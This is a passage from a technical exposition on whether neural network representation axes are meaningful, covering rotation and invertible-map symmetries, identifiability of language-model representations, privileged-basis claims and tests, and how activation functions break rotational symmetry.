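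The model's output depends on W only through WᵀW, the Gram matrix of the feature directions. Replacing W with OW, where O is orthogonal, leaves this matrix unchanged, so the model's output is also unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted WᵀW rather than W. They also plotted the length of each feature's direction and its overlap with the others, which can both be calculated from WᵀW.

The pentagon arrangement of five features in two dimensions shows what a plot of W would have added. These are the features' values on the first hidden coordinate, in one position and after a turn of 18 degrees:

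| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the turn | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.59 | 0.59 |

Before the rotation, the coordinate looks like a detector for feature 1. After the rotation, which leaves WᵀW unchanged, it seems to contrast feature 1 with feature 3 and to ignore feature 2.

It may seem odd that a model with a ReLU has no preferred hidden axes. The ReLU does act on each coordinate separately, but on the coordinates of x′, which are the features themselves. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and every entry of b is −0.31. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are 0.69, 0, −1.12, −1.12 and 0, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. This calculation never uses the individual coordinates of h. (A ReLU on h itself would end the freedom to rotate.)

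The gradient for this model is WS, where S is a symmetric n × n matrix that depends only on WᵀW and b, so a step of gradient descent turns W into W(I − ηS). After many steps, the trained matrix is W₀M, where M is the product of the factors (I − ηS) from each step. M depends on W₀ only through W₀ᵀW₀, and it also depends on the starting value of b. Training mixes the columns of W₀, which rearranges the features relative to each other. The orientation of the whole arrangement in the hidden space comes from the starting weights, and with a Gaussian start it is uniformly random.

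### When any invertible matrix will do

The toy model uses the same matrix to write into h and to read from it. Most networks use separate matrices, and this widens the freedom. If the next step computes Uh, then for any invertible matrix M,

Uh = (UM⁻¹)(Mh)

For any invertible matrix M, the network can store Mh in place of h and UM⁻¹ in place of U without changing its output. M need not be orthogonal, so it can also stretch and shear the space. At a width of 4,096, M has 16.8 million free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation.

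The extra freedom affects lengths and angles, which rotations preserve. Take the dog at (5, 0), the cat at (4, 3) and the truck at (−3, 4), and multiply every second coordinate by 5. If the weights that read the second coordinate shrink by the same factor, no output changes. The cosines do:

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Cat and truck | 0 | 0.92 |

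The cat's nearest neighbour by angle was the dog and is now the truck. The loss fixes the dot products between U and the embedding table, but not those within either table.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) works through the consequences for recommender systems. In the paper's models, the data X record which items each user has consumed, and the prediction is XABᵀ. Each entry is a dot product between a user's vector, a row of XA, and an item's vector, a row of B. One common way to train such a model penalises the squared size of ABᵀ. Multiplying the columns of A by any non-zero numbers and dividing the corresponding columns of B by the same numbers changes the cosines between items but not the predictions or the penalty. When there are as many coordinates as items, one optimal solution gives every pair of different items a cosine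 of 0, while another makes the same predictions but gives quite different cosines.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Rescaling one trained solution with 50 coordinates in three ways gave strikingly different results for which items were alike. An earlier comparison had found that this kind of training predicts held-out data better than penalising the two tables separately, so practitioners cannot simply dismiss it as a poor choice.

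Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did something similar with a trained classifier of handwritten digits, inserting an invertible matrix before the last layer and its inverse into that layer's weights. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' representations changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72. The Jaccard index divides the shared members by all the members of either list, so about eight of the ten neighbours stayed, and Cain is wrong to conclude that 28 per cent changed. Cain also chose the matrix, so the experiment shows that representations can differ this much without changing the predictions, but separately trained networks might differ much less.

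### How a penalty leaves only rotation

A squared penalty on both tables removes the stretching. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings, and add to the loss a multiple of

‖U‖² + ‖H‖²

where ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. Inserting M leaves the product UH alone but changes the penalty to ‖UM⁻¹‖² + ‖MH‖². With a single coordinate, M is just a number a. If U and H each contribute 1 to the penalty, the total becomes 1/a² + a². It is 2 at a = 1 or −1 and larger everywhere else. Stretching by 5 would raise it to 25.04.

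The general case works the same way. At an optimum, no slight stretch in any direction can lower the penalty, which requires UᵀU = HHᵀ. Call this matrix C, and suppose that U and H use all d dimensions, so that C is invertible. With A = MᵀM, the new penalty is

‖UM⁻¹‖² + ‖MH‖² = tr(C(A + A⁻¹))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A has positive eigenvalues a₁, a₂, …, and A + A⁻¹ has the eigenvalues aᵢ + 1/aᵢ. These are at least 2, and equal 2 only if aᵢ = 1. The penalty therefore stays at its minimum, 2 tr(C), only if A = I. This means that MᵀM = I, so M is orthogonal.

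Steck and colleagues reach the same result from the exact solution of their model. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the cosines are unique and the vectors can change only by rotation. Steck and colleagues add that unique cosines need not be good measures of similarity. In a deep network, ordinary weight decay has the same effect as this penalty where one layer computes h linearly and the next applies a linear map to it, except that the decay penalizes the first layer's weights instead of H.

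Gradient descent can have a similar effect without a penalty. Singh recalls an earlier result that, with very small steps, the difference between UᵀU and HHᵀ stays constant during training. If both tables start close to zero, the difference therefore stays close to zero, which is nearly the condition that the penalty imposes. More generally, the argument for a random draw covers rotations but not stretches. When M multiplies the embeddings, their gradient is multiplied by the transpose of M⁻¹. That equals M for every orthogonal matrix but not for a general stretch, so a stretched start doesn't lead to a correspondingly stretched solution. If the loss doesn't determine the stretch, the starting weights, the optimiser and any penalties do.

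Another remedy is to keep every vector at length 1 during training. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a reply to Steck and colleagues, argues that this removes the freedom to rescale coordinates, because rescaling would change the vectors' lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training is too late, because the arbitrary stretch has already distorted the angles. Bouhsine slightly overstates the result, which holds only if the vectors are varied enough. If the only item vectors are (±0.71, ±0.71), a stretch can turn them into (±0.87, ±0.5), which also have length 1. The cosine between the two vectors with positive first coordinates then rises from 0 to 0.5. Gupta and colleagues include this condition in their proof for image–text models. Even when the condition holds, the vectors can still be rotated, because rotation preserves their lengths.

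### Next-token predictors

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and has a vector g(y) for every token y. Its last step gives each token y a probability of coming next that is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Multiplying every f(x) by any invertible matrix leaves these probabilities unchanged if every g(y) is multiplied by the inverse transpose of that matrix.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the freedom goes no further. Suppose two models of the same width d, with vectors f, g and f′, g′, give the same probabilities for every text. For any two tokens a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both:

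f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

Choose d such pairs of tokens, and make the differences between their vectors the columns of a matrix D for one model and D′ for the other. The d equations become D′ᵀf′(x) = Dᵀf(x). If D and D′ are invertible,

f′(x) = (D′ᵀ)⁻¹Dᵀf(x)

The same matrix works for every text, so the two representations differ by one invertible linear map. The requirement that the differences span the space is called the diversity condition. Meeting it requires at least d + 1 possible answers, which a large vocabulary can provide. An image classifier with ten classes and 64 coordinates in its last hidden layer cannot meet it.

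Real models never give exactly equal probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues checked how closely the result holds. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They reduced each layer's vectors to their principal components and measured how well linear maps could match the vectors of different models. The last hidden layers matched much better than the three earlier layers tested, as the theory predicts. In image models, the match improved with more training data and larger networks.

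*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. Two equivalent models then have to be related by a linear map only in the parts of f(x) and the token differences that contribute to their dot products. For example, if f(x) has three coordinates but the token differences all lie in a plane, the height of f(x) above that plane doesn't affect any probability. Two equivalent models can therefore differ arbitrarily in that height.

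The result also implies that equivalent models must share some patterns but not others. In many models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part of the space that affects the probabilities, two such steps are parallel exactly when the log ratio of one pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the other pair's in every context. So if one model has this pattern, every model with the same probabilities has it too. Under similar conditions, the same holds for whether a linear probe can detect that a text is in English. An invertible map keeps parallel vectors parallel and gives every probe an equivalent one, but it can change every coordinate and every angle.

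These theorems assume that two models agree exactly and share a vocabulary. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that two models can be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the gap between predicted probabilities, and still have quite different last-layer representations. They distinguish statistical identifiability, which is agreement between training runs, from structural identifiability, which is agreement with the real variables behind the data. Roeder and colleagues' theorem is about statistical identifiability, so two runs could match perfectly and still both mix up the real variables.

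Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers, whose vectors reach the output through nonlinear steps. Suppose training fixes the network's outputs, and the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If L is small, the distances between outputs nearly determine the distances between the earlier layer's vectors. Two runs must then agree up to rotation, reflection and a shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound grows quickly with L, reaching 0.46 times the constant at a 10 per cent distortion. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to measure in real networks, although several common training techniques reduce it. Even at L = 0, where the error vanishes, the theorem does not determine the rotation.

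## Privileged, recurring and interpretable axes

People who think a network's axes are not arbitrary often say the network has a privileged basis. The phrase now covers several different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### The term "privileged basis"

The term goes back to the AI company Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when part of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". They say that a transformer's MLP activations have a privileged basis but its residual stream, queries, keys and values do not, and they see little sense in looking for neurons in those.

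Elhage and colleagues are more cautious in their 2022 work on superposition. They write that an activation function makes the basis directions special, which may encourage features to align with them. They stress that features often don't align, so a privileged basis is only a "minimal condition" for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

Both versions concern the architecture, but training can also treat axes differently, for example through the Adam optimiser. A basis is therefore best called privileged if either the architecture or the training process treats its axes differently from other directions. Features need not align with the privileged directions, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) allows for representations that cluster around them as well as ones that avoid them.

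Other researchers use "privileged" in a stronger sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls a privileged coordinate system meaningful. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, use "privileged axes" for axes on which brains and separately trained networks agree. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) requires the axes to be unique, identifiable and aligned with the training objective. De Varda and colleagues distinguish axes that recur across systems from axes that match interpretable features, but call both privileged.

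It is clearer to make four separate claims about a coordinate:

| Claim | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | The architecture or training treats its axis differently from other directions | Inspect the equations and the optimiser, or look for values that a randomly rotated network would not have |
| Recurring | Independently trained networks have a coordinate with a matching pattern of values | Match coordinates between networks |
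| Interpretable | It tracks a nameable feature better than a random direction does | Compare it with rotated axes |
| Monosemantic | It tracks only one feature | Examine everything it responds to |

A monosemantic coordinate is interpretable if someone can name its feature, but an interpretable coordinate need not be monosemantic. Axes that recur across networks must be privileged, because if training favoured no axis, each network's axes would be random and would match another network's no better than rotated axes do. Privileged axes need not recur, however.

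### Where the claims come apart

Suppose an MLP layer has 2,048 neurons and encodes 10,000 features, each of which changes the value of at least one neuron. The average neuron must then respond to nearly five features. Each neuron's axis is still privileged, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

An axis can respond to many features without being arbitrary. Suppose a 100-dimensional space encodes 100 independent, equally variable features along perpendicular directions, and coordinate 17 is 0.6 times the first feature plus about 0.08 times each of the other 99. The coordinate responds to every feature, but its correlation with the first is 0.6. A random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with that feature, and fewer than one in a billion would reach 0.6. A random axis would also respond to all 100 features, so polysemanticity alone cannot show whether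 an axis is arbitrary.

An axis can also stand out by size alone. In large transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in a post on the optimiser Adam, call such dimensions privileged because they are larger or more important than expected. Their size is reasonable evidence that these axes are special, since a random rotation would spread an extreme value over all the coordinates. But a large coordinate can carry no information about the input, as when it equals 60 for every input. Size can even be arbitrary, since the weights applied to a coordinate can compensate for any rescaling of it.

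In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) made a rotated copy of a transformer whose layer normalisation they had changed to work identically in every rotated basis. They multiplied every matrix that read from the residual stream by a random rotation, and every matrix that wrote to it by its transpose. The copy's test loss differed from the original's by much less than test losses differ between two separate training runs. So the copy computes essentially the same function, but a label that fitted coordinate 17 in the original no longer fits that coordinate in the copy.

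The original label may still be correct. If training favoured the original axes, each feature that lay along one of them now lies along a direction that mixes all the coordinates of the copy. The experiment shows that the same function can be computed without the original axes, but it doesn't show that training arrived at them at random.

The numbering of privileged axes may also be arbitrary. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that reordering a layer's units, along with their outgoing weights, gives an equivalent network. (The incoming weights move with the units.) Neuron 17 in one training run may therefore correspond to neuron 42 in another. A neuron's label can still be right, but it describes the neuron's pattern of responses rather than its number.

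Neuron 17 may also have no counterpart in another training run. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) distinguishes whether a layer can work in any basis from whether training always arrives at the same one. For example, a layer might need its neurons to separate certain inputs, while several different sets of neurons would do this equally well. Each run would then have privileged axes that did not recur in other runs.

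Matches between networks count as recurrence only if the networks are independent. Two fine-tuned versions of one language model will have many matching coordinates because both inherited them from that model. Brown and colleagues produced a milder form of this effect by giving two networks the same frozen early layers, which made their later neurons match better.

### Matching axes between systems

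To test for recurrence, researchers run the same inputs through two networks and calculate the correlation between every coordinate of one and every coordinate of the other. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of each coordinate, so a neuron correlates perfectly with a copy whose values are doubled.

Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, and paired units between networks in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit in the first network its best-correlated partner in the second, even if several units share a partner. One-to-one matching allows each partner only once and maximises the total correlation. The results differ if, for example, one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, because one-to-one matching leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

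Semi-matching has the opposite weakness. Khosla and Williams explain that it makes a wide network look similar to everything. Suppose networks X and Y have no neurons in common, and a larger network Z contains copies of all the neurons in both. Every neuron in X and Y then has a perfect partner in Z. The score also depends on the direction of the comparison, because many of Z's neurons have no good partner in X.

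Picking the best of many partners inflates the correlation. With 376 sentences and 768 coordinates unrelated to the target, the best absolute correlation would be about 0.17 by chance. De Varda and colleagues avoid this by choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring correlations on another. They also count negative correlations as matches, which suits coordinates whose sign is arbitrary. A negative correlation is a less convincing match when the activation function treats positive and negative values differently.

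De Varda and colleagues match a network's coordinates to those of other networks, to the responses of small regions in brain scans, and to properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A match with another network's coordinate is evidence that the coordinate recurs, while a match with a grammatical property bears on whether it is interpretable.

### The rotation test

Testing on held-out inputs removes matches caused by sampling noise, but arbitrary axes still get a positive score. In the 100-dimensional example, the best of 100 randomly oriented axes would correlate at a little under 0.3 with any given feature, and this correlation would persist on new inputs, so the native axes have to score above that baseline, not just above zero.

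The rotation test therefore calculates the matching score for three versions of the same representation:

1. the native axes;
2. random rotations of them;
3. the best rotation that a computer can find.

The native axes, the random rotations and the best rotation all give the same Gram matrix, so any difference between their scores must come from the choice of axes. If the native axes do no better than random rotations, they are arbitrary for this target. If they do as well as the best rotation, they fit the target as closely as any perpendicular axes could.

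Suppose that two independent, equally variable features are the targets, and that the native axes are 20 degrees away from them:

| Axes | Average correlation with the best-matching axis |
|---|---|
| Native | 0.94 |
| Random rotations | 0.90 |
| Best rotation | 1 |

The native axes score 0.94, but random axes reach 0.90 because in two dimensions no direction is more than 45 degrees from the nearest axis. The native axes score higher than random ones but are not the best available, and de Varda and colleagues report the same pattern for language models.

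They draw ten random rotations for each comparison and also apply each one partially, so a tenth of an 80-degree turn is an 8-degree turn. In a larger space, a rotation turns several perpendicular planes, each by its own angle, and a partial rotation scales every angle by the same fraction. If the native axes are special for the target, the score should generally fall as the rotation increases. To look for the best rotation, they start from the native axes, improve the score by gradient descent, and then measure it on held-out inputs. This search can miss the optimum, so the best possible score may be higher.

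Differences in scale can distort the test. If one coordinate out of 100 varies 20 times as much as the others, it dominates most of the rotated coordinates, which then match other features poorly. The native axes would match better than the rotated ones even if they were unusual only in the size of that one coordinate. De Varda and colleagues standardise each coordinate. They also leave out the first token of each sentence, because its vector was often orders of magnitude longer than the others and inflated the results.

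Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, apply a version of the test to single neurons. For each neuron, they find the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtract the highest correlation with any coordinate of a randomly mixed version of that model's layer. They average this "excess correlation" over four other models and call a neuron universal if the average exceeds 0.5, though they concede that no threshold is principled. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same measure at successive stages of training.

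The mixing matrix in this version contains independent Gaussian numbers, so it is not exactly a rotation. Each row is still a random direction, which is enough for a baseline in which axes are considered one at a time. With 100 million tokens of text, chance correlations from sampling are tiny, so the lack of a held-out set matters little.

### Why a label needs a control

The same baseline problem affects people who name a coordinate by inspecting it. Suppose someone compares the 64 coordinates of an embedding with 1,000 candidate properties, each encoded along its own direction, and reports the best match. Even if the axes are random, the best of the 64,000 pairs will typically have a cosine a little over 0.5, compared with about 0.125 for an ordinary pair. The coordinate really would track the property, but a randomly rotated copy of the embedding would have a coordinate that matches some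 other property equally well.

Looking at the inputs with the highest values on a coordinate can be just as misleading. An embedding usually places similar inputs close together, so the inputs furthest out in any direction, even a random one, often have something in common that an observer can name.

A fair control repeats the whole search on random directions, with the same inputs, candidate properties and number of attempts. If people write the labels, they should not know which examples come from native coordinates. Testing the labels on new inputs is also useful because it can confirm, for example, that a coordinate tracks woodland, but it does not show that the coordinate does so better than a random direction would.

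### The kurtosis test

A third method needs neither a second network nor a list of features. Elhage and colleagues proposed it in their 2023 study of the residual stream. They take the vector for one token and treat its d coordinates as if they were d draws from a single probability distribution. They then calculate the kurtosis of these draws and average it over many tokens. When the coordinates have a mean near 0, the kurtosis is approximately

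(average of xᵢ⁴) / (average of xᵢ²)²

The fourth powers give great weight to extreme values. The kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for a distribution with heavier tails.

Suppose the vector is a sum of features, a₁u₁ + … + aₖuₖ, where the a's are the features' strengths and the u's are random unit vectors. We can generate a random unit vector by drawing d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and equal variance, then scaling the result to length 1. This works because the joint distribution of those numbers is the same in every direction. When d is large, the scaling factor hardly varies, so each coordinate of each u is very nearly Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1/d.

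Multiplying a Gaussian by a constant gives another Gaussian, and so does adding independent ones. Every coordinate of the sum is therefore nearly Gaussian with the same variance:

(a₁² + … + aₖ²) / d

The d coordinates resemble d draws from one Gaussian, so their kurtosis should be close to 3. The exact expected value of the ratio above is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.99 at a width of 512. This result holds even with a single feature. It also doesn't require the features to have independent directions, because each token's vector still points in a random direction if training gives the whole arrangement a random orientation.

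An axis-aligned vector with a single 1 and 511 zeros has a ratio of 512. One outlier can also raise the ratio. If 511 coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one is 20, it is about 100. A high kurtosis therefore shows that the axes are special, but it doesn't show whether the large coordinates have any meaning. Values below 3 can be informative too. A vector whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 has a ratio of 1, because it points as far away from the axes as possible.

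A kurtosis slightly above or below 3 is weak evidence of privileged axes. The kurtosis of one random vector of width 512 typically varies by about 0.2, and averaging over tokens doesn't remove this variation if their vectors share a large common part. Elhage and colleagues also rotated their model's vectors at random and recalculated the kurtosis, which gives a better comparison than the theoretical value alone.

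Axes can be privileged even when the kurtosis is 3. Suppose that 512 features lie exactly along 512 axes and their strengths are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Every coordinate is then monosemantic, but the kurtosis is still 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider it unlikely, since they expect many features to be sparse. Superposition makes such an exception more plausible, because a coordinate that adds up many small contributions can look Gaussian even if each feature is sparse.

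Real MLP neurons can similarly have privileged axes even when their kurtosis is close to a Gaussian's. Gurnee and colleagues measured the kurtosis of each neuron's input to its activation function, across many tokens rather than across the coordinates of one token. It was about 3, as for a Gaussian, for most neurons that were not universal. These neurons' axes are still privileged because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

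## How activation functions break rotational symmetry

When an activation function acts on each coordinate separately, the result depends on whether a rotation comes before or after it. ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0), and rotating that 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the two results differ in length as well as direction.

One mismatch doesn't settle the matter, because the next layer can apply any matrix it likes, including one that stretches. Suppose a layer passes ReLU(z) to a matrix U. Someone turns z by 45 degrees before the ReLU and looks for a new matrix U′ that restores the old output for every z. Three vectors are enough to defeat the attempt:

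| z | ReLU(z) | Turned by 45 degrees, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The first row requires U′ to send (0.71, 0) to zero, so the first coordinate has no effect on its output. The second row then requires U to send (1, 0) to zero. The third row then requires U′ to send (0.71, 0.71) to zero, so the second coordinate has no effect either. U′ is therefore zero, and it can replace U only if U is also zero.

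The argument applies only when ReLU receives both positive and negative inputs. If all the coordinates of z are positive before and after the rotation, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the next matrix can undo the rotation just as in a linear network.

### What can pass through ReLU

Let A be an invertible matrix applied just before the ReLU. The next layer can compensate for every possible z if there is an invertible matrix B with

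ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z)

since it can then multiply its own weights by B⁻¹. Write eⱼ for the vector with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. Three choices of z determine what A can be:

- **z = −eⱼ.** The right side is zero. The left side is the ReLU of minus column j of A, so that column has no negative entries.
- **z = eⱼ.** The left side is column j of A, which ReLU leaves alone, and the right side is column j of B. So B = A.
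- **z = qeⱼ − peₖ**, where row i of A has two positive entries, p in column j and q in column k. Coordinate i of Az is pq − qp = 0. But ReLU(z) = qeⱼ, so coordinate i of the right side is pq, which is positive. No row can therefore have two positive entries.

Each row of A has exactly one non-zero entry, because an invertible matrix has no rows of all zeros, and these entries fall in different columns. A therefore only reorders the coordinates and multiplies each by a positive number. Every such matrix commutes with ReLU, meaning ReLU(Az) = A ReLU(z), because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c.

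The columns of an orthogonal matrix have length 1, so every multiplier must be 1 and only reorderings remain. With 2,048 neurons, as in the original transformer's MLP, the orthogonal transformations have about 2.1 million free parameters, and the ReLU removes all of them. Each neuron's scale is still arbitrary, so a difference in how high two ReLU neurons' values reach has no meaning.

### Intertwiner groups

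*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended this analysis to other activation functions. It defines the intertwiner group of an activation function σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

Their general proof differentiates both sides with respect to zⱼ. For coordinate i this gives

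σ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢₙzₙ) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ)

If row i of A has non-zero entries in columns j and k, then varying zₖ while holding zⱼ fixed leaves the right side unchanged, but the sum inside σ′ on the left takes every value. So σ′ must be constant, which makes σ a straight line. If σ is not a straight line and is differentiable except at a few points, A can therefore again only reorder and rescale the coordinates. It remains to find the numbers λ for which σ(λz) is a constant multiple of σ(z).

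| Activation function | Matrices that pass through |
|---|---|
| None | Every invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reorderings with positive rescaling |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them | The same |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Reorderings only |
| GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU in GPT-2 | Reorderings only |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to e^(−z²/2) | Reorderings with sign flips, which the function erases |
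| Powers such as z² | Reorderings with any non-zero rescaling |

Tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, is not among the functions they worked out, but we can again ask which values of λ make tanh(λz) a constant multiple of tanh(z). Tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so λ = −1 works and the next layer can undo the flip. No positive λ other than 1 works. For large z, tanh(λz) and tanh(z) both approach 1, so the constant multiple would have to be 1, and the two functions would have to be equal. Tanh therefore allows reorderings and sign flips. For example, a tanh neuron that is high for praise and low for complaints could just as well have been low for praise and high for complaints.

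The definition allows only matrices, so it slightly understates the freedom of a sigmoid network. The sign of a sigmoid neuron is arbitrary too, because the sigmoid of −z is 1 minus the sigmoid of z, and the next layer can absorb the 1 into its bias.

GELU can almost be rescaled the way ReLU can. For standard Gaussian inputs z and a large scale factor λ, Godfrey and colleagues estimate that GELU(λz) and λGELU(z) typically differ by about 0.127λ, roughly a fifth of the typical size of λGELU(z).

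The group for ReLU also picks out the coordinate axes, because its members only swap and stretch the rays that run from the origin along the positive axes. They can send a direction that lies off the axes to infinitely many others. For example, rescaling the first coordinate takes (1, 1) to (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this may justify the practice of studying single neurons in ReLU networks, and they tested the idea by rotating the layers of trained image networks.

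If training runs differed only in the order and scale of their neurons, a matrix that reorders and rescales neurons could join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another without reducing accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues tried this with 32 pairs of small image classifiers. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent, but an unrestricted linear map did clearly better. So the activation function makes each network's axes special, but the two networks' neurons are not simply reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

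### Gated layers in current language models

The MLPs of Llama 3 and many other current language models multiply two vectors together:

MLP(x) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. This product would break the rotational symmetry even without the SiLU. For example, (1, 1) ⊙ (1, −1) = (1, −1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees first changes the product to (0, 1.41) ⊙ (1.41, 0) = (0, 0), and no later matrix can turn (0, 0) back into (1, −1).

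To see what does pass through, leave out the SiLU for a moment and let A act on the first vector, g, and C on the second, u. The next layer can compensate if

(Ag) ⊙ (Cu) = B(g ⊙ u)

for all g and u. Multiplied out, coordinate i of the left side contains a term aᵢⱼcᵢₖgⱼuₖ for every pair j and k. The right side contains only terms in which j = k. So aᵢⱼcᵢₖ must be zero whenever j and k differ, and this forces row i of both matrices to have a single non-zero entry, in the same column. The two vectors can be reordered, but only together, a condition that *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) also states for the full layer with its SiLU.

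*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that each coordinate of W_up x can be multiplied by any non-zero number without changing the output, if the matching column of W_down is divided by the same number. The gate's coordinates cannot be rescaled this way, because SiLU(cz) is not a constant multiple of SiLU(z), as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out.

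The multiplier can be −1, so the sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) counts these flips among the exact symmetries of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. This matters when labeling neurons by the inputs that give the highest values. A neuron's large values are always positive in a GELU network, but in a gated network the strongly negative values are just as important, and chance in training determines which extreme is positive.

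A neuron's scale is arbitrary too, but it affects training, as it does with stretched embeddings. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that enlarging a neuron's W_up weights and shrinking its W_down weights to compensate changes their gradients in opposite directions.

### A toy model with neurons

In the toy model of superposition, the hidden vector was h = Wx, and the output depended on W only through WᵀW. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer:

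h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When an activation function is applied to the neurons, rotating W generally changes the output, so each entry of W has a meaning. Row j lists how strongly each feature drives neuron j, so Elhage and colleagues could plot W itself.

They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three-quarters as important as the one before. These small models were hard to optimise, so for each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss. The arrangement of the best model depended on how often the features were present:

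| Chance that a given feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, encoding 3 features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, encoding 5 features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, encoding 6 features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | None | 5, encoding 8 features |
| 0.04 or less | None | 5, with a pair of neurons for each feature |

When features are common, the model gives the five most important ones a neuron each and drops the rest. As features become rarer, they start to share neurons. In the second row, two neurons encode three features in a kind of binary code in which one feature activates both neurons and the other two each activate a different one. In the last row, five neurons form ten pairs, enough for each of the ten features to have its own.

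No neuron in the last row is monosemantic, but the axes still matter, because each feature involves only two of the five neurons. A feature along a random direction would involve all five.

Elhage and colleagues warn that this model has a serious weakness, because its task is to copy the input and the hidden ReLU only hinders that. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, so that the neurons operate where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Without biases, a model with enough features imitates a bias by averaging over many features. The researchers therefore turned to a task that needs the ReLU, outputting the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons can compute each absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Features aligned with neurons in this task too.

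### Functions without preferred axes

A nonlinear function need not favour any axis. Suppose it changes only the length of a vector and keeps its direction:

f(x) = s(|x|) x/|x|

where s is any function of a single number. A rotation Q leaves lengths alone, so

f(Qx) = s(|x|) Qx/|x| = Qf(x)

An activation that applies tanh to a vector's length and keeps its direction shrinks (1, −1) from length 1.41 to 0.89, giving (0.63, −0.63). Rotating the result by 45 degrees counterclockwise gives (0.89, 0). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the activation also shrinks to (0.89, 0).

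In two or more dimensions, only functions of this form commute with every orthogonal transformation. Take the reflection that keeps x fixed and reverses everything perpendicular to it. It must also keep f(x) fixed, so f(x) has no part perpendicular to x and is a multiple of it. Rotations connect any two vectors of the same length, so the multiple can depend only on length. (If s takes negative values, the vector reverses, but it stays on the same line.)

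Such functions are called isotropic. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, used them to build networks whose neurons can be replaced wholesale. In a network with three weight matrices, W₃f(W₂f(W₁x)), let RΛQᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the middle one, with Λ diagonal. R can then move forwards through the activation function and Qᵀ can move backwards:

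W₃f(RΛQᵀf(W₁x)) = (W₃R) f(Λf(QᵀW₁x))

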